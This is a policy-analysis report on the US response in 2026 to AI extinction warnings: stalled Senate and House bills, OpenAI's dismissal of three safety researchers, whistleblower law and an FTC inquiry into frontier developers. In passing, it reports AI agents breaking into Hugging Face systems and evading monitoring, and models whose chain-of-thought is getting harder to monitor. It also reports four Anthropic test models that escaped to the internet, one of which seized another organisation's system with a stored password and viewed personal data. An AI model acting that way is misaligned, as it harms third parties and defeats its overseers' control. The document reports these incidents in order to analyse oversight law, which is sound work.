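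Some sceptics suspected a campaign because a Wall Street Journal exclusive quoting Coxon appeared 18 minutes before his posts. He had evidently planned the publicity, but people who resign with a message often do, and his planning does not explain why Hubinger and the others agreed with him.

### The reaction in Congress

Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) described the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from staff at the two companies. Democrats led the calls for new rules, and some Republicans joined them. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that within three days, dozens of members had called for urgent action.

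The senior Democrat on one committee did not feel the pressure. Speaking anonymously, the lawmaker said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

Most of the responses were existing bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, promoted their FRONTIER Act. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a "kill switch" bill that he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on a federal testing programme. Coxon's posts had given them an audience, but in the parts of their letter that Solender (2026) quotes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they based their argument on the break-ins by AI agents, not on the posts.

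Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) describes it as outlawing superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits.

| Bill | Main provisions | Department responsible |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (September version) | Large frontier developers must publish frameworks that cover catastrophic risk. Federal law displaces state laws on AI development for three years | Commerce |
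| Hawley and Blumenthal | A federal programme tests advanced AI and assesses dangers such as loss of control | Energy |
| Lieu and Moran | Powerful models must have a kill switch, and the government can order a shutdown | Homeland Security |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence becomes illegal, and development of advanced AI pauses | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

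The bills would put different departments in charge. Trahan wanted the Commerce Department to lead in public view, rather than have the work "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This question did not arise for drugs in 1962 because the Food and Drug Administration already existed.

### What the Senate draft would have done

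The bill most likely to become law in 2026 was a different one, which Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Coxon's posts therefore drew attention to talks that had already begun, much as thalidomide drew attention to Kefauver's existing drug bill.

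The senators had published no text. Outsiders knew about the draft only through unnamed Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks, who spoke to Reuters. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises their account. The bill would apply only to the most capable models, which in the United States meant those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It would create a duty of care requiring these companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

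The bill would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

The power to block a model's release would have mattered most. SB 53 gives California no clear power to stop a dangerous model whose developer has told the truth. The Senate draft would have given a federal agency roughly the power the FDA had in 1960, when Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market while she waited for better evidence. The comparison is inexact because a drug company had to apply to the FDA before selling a drug, and it is unclear whether the senators meant AI developers to wait for permission. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have.

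In exchange for a federal duty, the law would pre-empt state laws. That might remove parts of SB 53, depending on wording that nobody outside the talks had seen. If the federal duty proved weak, or officials did not enforce it, the country could end up with less protection than before. The cigarette labelling law of 1965 carried a similar risk, since it required one warning on packets and stopped states from requiring any others.

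The main disagreement was over who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify them. Republicans generally wanted industry to have a larger role. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the idea that the danger was a hoax, but he thought companies should first work out how to regulate themselves and that Congress could then put some of the results into law.

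Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations and had doubts about them. She wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and she opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

### From momentum to standstill

On 10 September, two days after Coxon's posts, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce their bill as early as the following week. A day later, Gold (2026) described Cantwell's objections in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* and predicted difficulties ahead. On 14 September, it still seemed the talks might advance that week. On 15 September, Thune said he would see whether the bill "gets any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote.

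The House was even less likely to act. It had four working days left before a recess that would last until after the November election. Some Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson thought the fears of extinction were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies.

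On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and explained that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any markup, a committee session to amend a bill and vote on it, would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress.

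Cruz had already cancelled one markup before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation. A Senate committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act on 5 August. In at least this case, the effort to protect injured users did not help the effort against catastrophic risk, because the two competed for the same committee's time.

### Trump's voluntary accord

President Trump opposed new restrictions on AI companies. On 14 September he posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had tremendous power over the companies. But Cruz and Klobuchar spent September negotiating a power to stop dangerous models, which suggests the government did not clearly have one.

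On 29 September, the day the Senate standstill became public, Trump and Johnson hosted the industry's leaders at the White House and appeared before the press with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. Trump and the executives reached a voluntary accord, and companies have since been adopting the safety framework he laid out for them.

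In August the administration had also drawn up a voluntary framework for reviewing models, which it had not published by mid-September. Democrats were still pressing for an explanation in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

A secret framework makes exposure much harder. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and an employee can report a developer for breaking it. But breaking a voluntary, unpublished promise is not illegal, and an internal record of the failure does not contradict anything the public has heard.

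### No victim and no document

Coxon could not point to anyone a frontier model had killed or injured. The 2024 story about OpenAI's exit agreements at least had a victim in Daniel Kokotajlo, whose savings were under threat. Coxon had given up his unvested equity by choice, which made him more credible but did not make him a victim.

Coxon also does not seem to have released any internal document, which hurts his case because a document could have proved his accusation. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. He also wrote that many executives chose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but expressed fear in private. Emails showing this would have been damning. Instead, Hubinger said it openly, and Amodei said on television that he mostly agreed. After that, a frightened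 email from an Anthropic executive would be hard to turn into a scandal.

Coxon made the harm easier to grasp than the signatories of the 2024 right-to-warn letter did. His warning that "It could kill us all" was easy to repeat, and he explained part of how it might happen. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". The July breach had already provided a real example of the hacking. But he did not explain how these abilities would lead to everyone's death, which is the part people would need to picture.

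### What the public thinks

Polls suggest that the warning is familiar and that most people take it at least somewhat seriously. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly.

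These answers are weaker evidence of understanding than they look. A person can be "somewhat concerned" about extinction without any idea of how AI might cause it, and people tend to agree that a threat to human survival is concerning once a pollster has mentioned it. It is also impossible to tell how much of the concern is due to Coxon without a matching poll from just before 8 September.

The polls also do not show how much the issue matters to voters compared with prices, health care or immigration. The politicians' behaviour is a better guide. House leaders went home for six weeks before an election without voting on AI safety, so they probably did not expect to lose seats over it. They may have misjudged the voters, but the election result cannot show whether they did, because people were voting on so many other issues.

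In an AP-NORC poll published three weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax, majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast. This is encouraging for supporters of regulation. When voters have no fixed view on a question, a president's opinion can quickly divide them along party lines, but that had not happened on this question by October.

### The sceptics' case

Critics of Coxon disagreed about what was wrong with his warning. Some saw it as advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warning of extinction is also a way to tell customers and investors how powerful the technology is. Tenbarge describes a campaign by billionaires to profit from the public's panic. The suspicion is reasonable, since both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public.

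The suspicion that AI warnings are marketing fits the executives better than it fits Coxon. He gave up his Anthropic shares, although his OpenAI equity could still gain value if the whole industry looked more powerful. Asking for a ban on improving a product would also be a strange way to market it. Even if a warning does help a company's business, it can still be true.

Other critics thought the warning was exaggerated. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, called it alarmist, and Johnson and the anonymous Democrat held similar views. Their doubts about the numbers were reasonable, because Hubinger's 10 per cent was a personal estimate and nobody can reliably calculate such a figure. But that uncertainty does not make the risk small. If the people who know the systems best cannot rule out a disaster, the sensible response is to find out more, and a testing programme such as Hawley and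 Blumenthal's would do that even if Coxon is wrong.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. This is only partly fair, because Coxon had suggested a temporary ban. But he had no bill, and the bill with the best chance of passing did not include such a ban.

Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Perhaps they never had, but the companies may have expected the rules to be bearable. Philip Morris, for example, backed the 2009 tobacco law and survived it.

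### Why no law followed

Congress had very little time between Coxon's posts and the election, which helps to explain why there was no law in September. It has sometimes passed a major bill within weeks, as it did with the bank rescue of 2008, but usually only in an acute crisis. The lack of time does not explain why Cruz and Klobuchar could not even introduce a bill, since the talks had been going on since July or earlier. By early December, a month after the election, there was still no statute.

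Party control explains more, since Republicans held both chambers and the White House. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence". Johnson would not schedule a vote, and Trump might well have vetoed a strong bill. But the Republicans Cruz, Thune and Hawley wanted legislation. Thune and Klobuchar had also got a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress, when Democrats held the Senate and the presidency, but it did not become law.

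Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a Republican majority needs Democratic votes, and the disagreement over pre-emption could block the bill. Some Democrats and safety groups would not give up state laws for a weak federal standard, while a single national rule was a large part of the bill's appeal to industry and many Republicans. Both positions were reasonable. SB 53 was already law, and its supporters would have been giving it up for a text they had not read.

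The evidence for lobbying is weaker than one might expect. OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements on 9 September, and *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that it was the most supportive of the Senate talks. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, was too generous when he said, "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated." According to Alex Bores, OpenAI had helped to weaken New York's RAISE Act, and a company that dislikes state laws has good reason to support a federal law that overrides them. Lobbyists may also have influenced the argument over who tests the models, whose details would matter most to the companies and be hardest for outsiders to see.

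The disagreements over testing and pre-emption probably stopped the bill in September, and the House and the White House would probably have stopped it later. Nothing in the episode made these positions embarrassing. When Senator Levin read out Goldman Sachs's emails in 2010, opposing financial reform began to look like defending Goldman. Opposing the AI bill in September 2026 did not mean siding with a disgraced company, since the largest companies were asking for regulation themselves.

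It also mattered that the draft was unfinished. Kefauver's bill had been public for a year when thalidomide reached the front page, and the financial reform bill was ready for a vote when the Goldman hearing took place. Attention can help pass a finished bill, but it is much less useful to negotiators who are still deciding what their bill should do, because it may fade before they agree.

### What changes in January

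None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. Opponents had blocked another bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board. Obernolte and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act was still an outline. Casar had begun to promote a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason.

From January 2027 Republicans will no longer control both chambers. In September many Democrats had said they would deal with AI once they had a majority, and Joe Morelle of New York called it "one of our top priorities in the next Congress". A Democratic majority could hold hearings and pass a bill through its own chamber. The bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Democrats are also divided over pre-emption, so a change in party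 control will not settle the argument that held up the Senate bill.

The proposal for a select committee on AI may matter sooner than any of the bills. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona suggested one in September, and Lieu had privately suggested the same idea to House Democratic leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to pursue it. Some members disliked the idea because it might take work from existing committees, but the Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported it because the panel could "do that work for me".

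Such a committee might not have the power to write laws, but the House could give it the power to subpoena companies. Levin's subcommittee got the Goldman emails that way. If frontier developers have records of safeguards failing while they told the public the safeguards worked, the committee could subpoena those records without any employee having to risk a career.

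## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about three weeks after Jacob Coxon explained on X why he had chosen to leave Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Nolan recounts that OpenAI had just alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its AI agents.

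### What each side says

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach with Redwood Research. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Both studied how well people can monitor a model by reading its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

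OpenAI said that a "thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. It has not said publicly what the information was or who received it.

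The researchers replied on 8 October with posts on X and a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They said the company had given each of them a different reason for the dismissal.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
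| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, removed sensitive details from material before sending it, and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |

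Balesni believes the real reason was that they put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. Korbak says nobody gave him details or put anything in writing.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a second statement, in which the company said all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That suggests the work with METR was at least part of the complaint, as Korbak says.

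According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes the suspected leak as one of model designs. Disappearing messages could be a sign that someone was hiding a leak, but many people who work on security use them out of habit. The setting may also leave OpenAI unable to show what the messages contained and the researchers unable to show that they were harmless.

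The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak could have told METR something that the investigation needed but OpenAI considered off limits, especially if the rules were changing as he worked. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they do not "believe" they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. This is mainly a claim about what they were permitted to do, and OpenAI could disagree with it in good faith. They deny outright being the source of a September article in The Information about newer models being harder to monitor.

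The motive is harder to judge. Of the three cases, Wang's fits least well with the theory that OpenAI was purging safety staff, because the reason she reports for her dismissal did not involve outside evaluators. If her account is complete, though, her dismissal was also the harshest.

### A letter from Congress

The three do not appear to have sued OpenAI or filed a formal complaint by early December, although a report to California's Attorney General could be confidential. The state subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the dismissals, but the subpoena concerned cybersecurity.

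The main official response came from Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who co-wrote the bill to ban superintelligence. He and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, describing the three as "apparent whistleblowers". *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions. The lawmakers asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

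Casar asked for answers by 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any. Like the members of Congress who questioned Altman about exit agreements in 2024, the signatories had no subpoena to compel answers.

### How SB 53 might apply

No court has considered whether California's SB 53 protected the three researchers, and too little is public for a firm answer. Assuming they worked in California, all three were probably "covered employees", meaning staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak and Balesni's job was to study monitoring, and they had just investigated agents that evaded it. The argument for Wang is slightly weaker because Forlini describes her as a programme manager, and OpenAI could argue that she organised the work without being responsible for the risk. But she co-led the safety cases programme, and the legislature asked courts to interpret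 the law generously.

It is much less clear that anyone disclosed a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. A model design or a description of OpenAI's infrastructure is not a danger in itself. The researchers' best argument would start from their statement that monitoring had become less effective on Astra-class models, OpenAI's newest at the time. A model whose reasoning people cannot follow might escape their control before they notice. An employee would need only reasonable cause to believe that this could result in a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it.

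OpenAI could answer that poor monitoring makes many dangers harder to catch but is not itself a specific danger. That seems the stronger argument unless the researchers had a particular model and harm in mind. SB 53 would also protect a report that OpenAI had violated SB 53 itself, but the three have not publicly alleged this.

The choice of recipient is a bigger problem, because SB 53 does not protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He commented before the researchers had given their side and did not say whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss them.

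Bullock's view is understandable, because an employee who gives a company's designs to an outsider cannot control where they go next. It is less persuasive for METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate. An employee in Korbak's position has to talk to the evaluator to do his job, yet has no statutory protection if the company later decides he said too much.

Balesni may have a better claim based on what he said inside OpenAI. According to the letter, he discussed his work on monitoring with board members and senior executives. If he warned them of a danger that met the standard, SB 53 would protect that warning. If the warning probably contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. A well-documented breach of its information policy might be enough to prove this. But Balesni has described these discussions as work that he thought senior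 colleagues supported, which makes it harder to present them as warnings that the company wanted to punish.

This is also why the word "whistleblower" fits the three awkwardly. Casar uses it because he thinks OpenAI punished people for revealing something, but the researchers say in their defence that they were doing ordinary work with the company's approval.

### What the federal bill would change

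Federal law currently offers people in their position little protection. It generally covers private-sector workers only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and warnings about AI safety usually fall outside those categories. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap by protecting employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law.

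The phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak. The bill also has no equivalent of SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real.

Casar's letter, citing the New York Times, says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. SB 53 would have protected the employees for reporting a danger only if they reasonably connected the poor monitoring to a possible disaster on the scale the law describes. Grassley's bill sets a lower threshold, so they could have pointed to the smaller and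 much more likely danger that a model would break into somebody's computers, provided that it threatened public safety or national security.

The bill's remedies follow the usual federal model. An employee who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not decide in time, go to federal court. Awards could include reinstatement, back pay and damages. The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep such disputes out of court.

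It would probably not have protected messages to METR, because it covers reports to the government and within the company. So it would help the researchers mainly if they could show that OpenAI had punished them for an internal warning.

The bill has not advanced since Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The amendment would also cover contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

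Sayidali and colleagues observe that Congress wrote its financial whistleblower laws after disasters that insiders had failed to report, such as the collapse of Enron and the 2008 crash. They want Congress to act before a disaster this time. The dispute over the three dismissals gives legislators a reason to act early, but the facts are so unclear that an opponent could cite the same case to argue that companies need to protect their secrets.

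### Whether the dismissals silenced anyone

The researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was to expect the same treatment if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. An OpenAI research leader denied this in a memo to staff quoted by NPR: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Neither statement is good evidence of how staff behaved afterwards, because the researchers have an interest in showing that the dismissals did harm and OpenAI has an interest in denying it. Nobody outside the company can count the warnings that employees withheld. Still, some chilling effect seems very likely. According to the letter, if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". People who do not know where the line is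 tend to stay well away from it. A report that the company had looked through personal phones must have made them more careful.

OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell outside researchers, as requested in the letter. Surprisingly, the memo said the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations of the researchers it had just dismissed for breach of trust. That agreement makes the dispute look narrower than the public argument suggested.

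Most people had never heard of chain-of-thought monitoring, and the letter's warning that it was getting worse reached the national press only because of how the three researchers had lost their jobs. But the public learned little new about the danger itself, since The Information had already reported concerns about monitoring and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly called the trend negative. As with the exit agreements in 2024, the treatment of staff was easier to report than the risks they worked on.

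The dismissals had a modest effect in Congress. Rep. Greg Casar had been pressing OpenAI since before they happened. On 10 August he led dozens of members in demanding more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security lapses, and he judged both replies inadequate, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). His October letter had only 20 signatories. The approaching election may explain the smaller number, but there is no sign that the dismissals brought him many new allies.

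In the letter, the 20 Democrats connected the dismissals to a much larger demand. OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and they wanted it to continue the pause until there was independent oversight. That would have been a serious constraint, though the company was free to refuse.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The researchers' most practical fear was that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to deny METR access. On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman had promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Nolan reports that he was following Anthropic, which had said it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices and assess its models. After the dismissals, OpenAI said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, according to NPR. The dispute may have made Altman's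 promise more embarrassing to break, but OpenAI could still withdraw it at any time.

Evaluators are a promising source of inside information. The August report by METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face breach was far more specific than the 2024 right-to-warn letter or Coxon's posts, and it did not depend on a leak. But if Korbak is right about why he lost his job, even authorised contact with an evaluator can be risky for an employee.

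OpenAI also gave the two groups only six days of access, according to Nolan, and they called their investigation "brief". Longer access would help, but the public would still learn only what the company let an evaluator examine and publish.

Such evaluators are in a much weaker position than bank examiners, who work for a government agency and have a legal right to banks' cooperation. METR could investigate OpenAI only because the company invited it, and METR had no power to order changes. An evaluator who depends on a company for access also has a reason to avoid a fight over what to publish, even if nobody at the company makes a threat.

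Evaluators also need employees to tell them which records exist, how to interpret ambiguous logs and which questions the company would rather they did not ask. Korbak did this kind of work for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. If his successor answers only what METR asks and checks every sentence with a lawyer, METR will learn less from the same formal access.

### The supply of internal documents

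The three researchers do not appear to have released any internal safety records, before or after OpenAI dismissed them. They sent their complaint to the company's oversight bodies, asked it to circulate the letter internally, and wrote that they would rather have stayed out of the news. Merrell Williams and Frances Haugen, by contrast, copied company papers before they left. People who care about a company's mission and hope to influence it from within are much less likely to copy its papers, and frontier developers employ many such people in safety roles.

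Leaks still occur. Somebody told The Information about the monitoring problem, and the New York Times learned of warnings that executives had received before the breach. But a report based on unnamed sources is easier to deny than a document that anyone can read, and conversations on Signal may leave no document.

Those earlier warnings may be the most important record in the affair, if anyone wrote them down. OpenAI's 31 August reply to Casar did not mention them, according to his letter. An email in which an executive put a release date ahead of monitoring would come close to being a damning document about catastrophic risk, particularly if OpenAI was then telling the public that its monitoring worked. An outside evaluator might never see such an email, because it concerns a management decision and could fall outside what the company agrees to show. A covered employee would have a reasonable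 claim to protection under SB 53 for taking it to the Attorney General, but not for giving it to a newspaper.

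## The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and other powers over frontier developers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand internal records from most American companies, and in October 2026 it sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. If OpenAI has emails showing that executives put release dates ahead of monitoring, the FTC could get them without an employee leaking them.

### The inquiry so far

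The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told Reuters that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had been concerned about the companies before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and that the breach made the matter more urgent. The Reuters story, published by BNN Bloomberg as *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), calls the investigation the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents. It was the first only by a federal agency, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

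On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC's lawyers can use these to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew, which would reveal any damning document. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

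On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment on the investigation. In its S-1, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. Anthropic also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The evidence that the FTC is singling Anthropic out is weak so far, because OpenAI received the same kind of demand on the same day.

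The FTC also plans to demand information from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach. The FTC's consumer protection law does not cover most non-profits, but the agency can demand relevant records from anyone who holds them. METR's notes could be valuable, but a developer may become warier of outside evaluators if whatever it shows them can end up with a federal agency.

### What makes a safety claim deceptive

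Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress added those words in 1938, a few months before it passed the drug law that followed the diethylene glycol deaths.

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what people buy or how they use a product. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

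Suppose a developer claims on its website that staff monitor all its AI agents during tests, but its records show that nobody monitored some of the riskiest ones. The claim is specific and false, and a reasonable customer could believe it. It is less clear whether the claim is material. A student who uses a chatbot for homework may not care how the developer tests its models, but a bank that connects an agent to its accounts surely would. The FTC also generally presumes that explicit claims are material. A vague claim such as "we take safety seriously" would probably not support a case.

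The agency has brought cases like this before. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools, of exaggerating what the scanners could detect. Evolv settled and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

Developers often make their most specific promises in long technical documents that few customers read, but the FTC may still be able to act if they break those promises. It has pursued companies for breaking their privacy policies since the late 1990s, even though hardly anyone reads them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which in effect gives the FTC promises to enforce.

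### Dangers a company has admitted

Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), so it would be hard to accuse the company of concealing that danger. But the FTC does not accept that small print cures a misleading advertisement, and a warning somewhere in about 94 pages of risk factors would not excuse telling ordinary users that the product was safe. If a developer were just as candid in its advertising, the FTC would have no deception to punish.

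The agency would then have to prove unfairness. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Admitting a danger gives a company limited protection here, because a warning lets customers avoid a product but does not help a stranger whose computer an escaped agent breaks into.

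The S-1 describes such a case, which Almazora (2026) recounts in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*. An error during cybersecurity testing left a test environment connected to the internet. Four models got out and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system, then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight. It has since suspended some of these tests.

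The FTC could argue that careless containment of a model is unfair, as it has long argued about careless data security. A federal appeals court accepted the data security argument in 2015, in a case against the Wyndham hotel chain. The argument about containment would be weakest on injury, because a judge might not consider one person's data and some altered settings substantial harm.

The word "likely" is a bigger problem for a catastrophe that has not happened. In a case against LabMD, a medical laboratory, the FTC argued that a small chance of a very large injury could be enough. In 2016 a federal appeals court doubted this, objecting that something with a low likelihood is not "likely". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, which might not count as likely on the court's reading.

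The current Commission has also been reluctant to hold developers responsible for what users might do with their tools. In December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake product reviews. That decision would make it awkward for the FTC to sue a developer because somebody might use its model to build a weapon. Ferguson seems more interested in what developers do themselves. In September he suggested that they should be liable if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks.

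Securities law may have done more than consumer law to make the four escapes public. Anthropic had not disclosed them before it filed the S-1, and investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of such a filing. But securities law creates this pressure only when a company wants to sell shares, and it protects investors rather than the people whose systems the models entered.

### What the FTC can compel and order

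A civil investigative demand can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. A company that objects can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand, and judges usually do so if it is relevant and not too burdensome.

The public sees little of the evidence the FTC collects. Executives testify in private, and the documents are exempt from public records requests. Senator Levin's staff also compelled Goldman Sachs to hand over its emails, but Levin then read them out at a televised hearing. An equally bad email from a frontier developer could stay in the FTC's files until the agency brought a case, or permanently if it never did.

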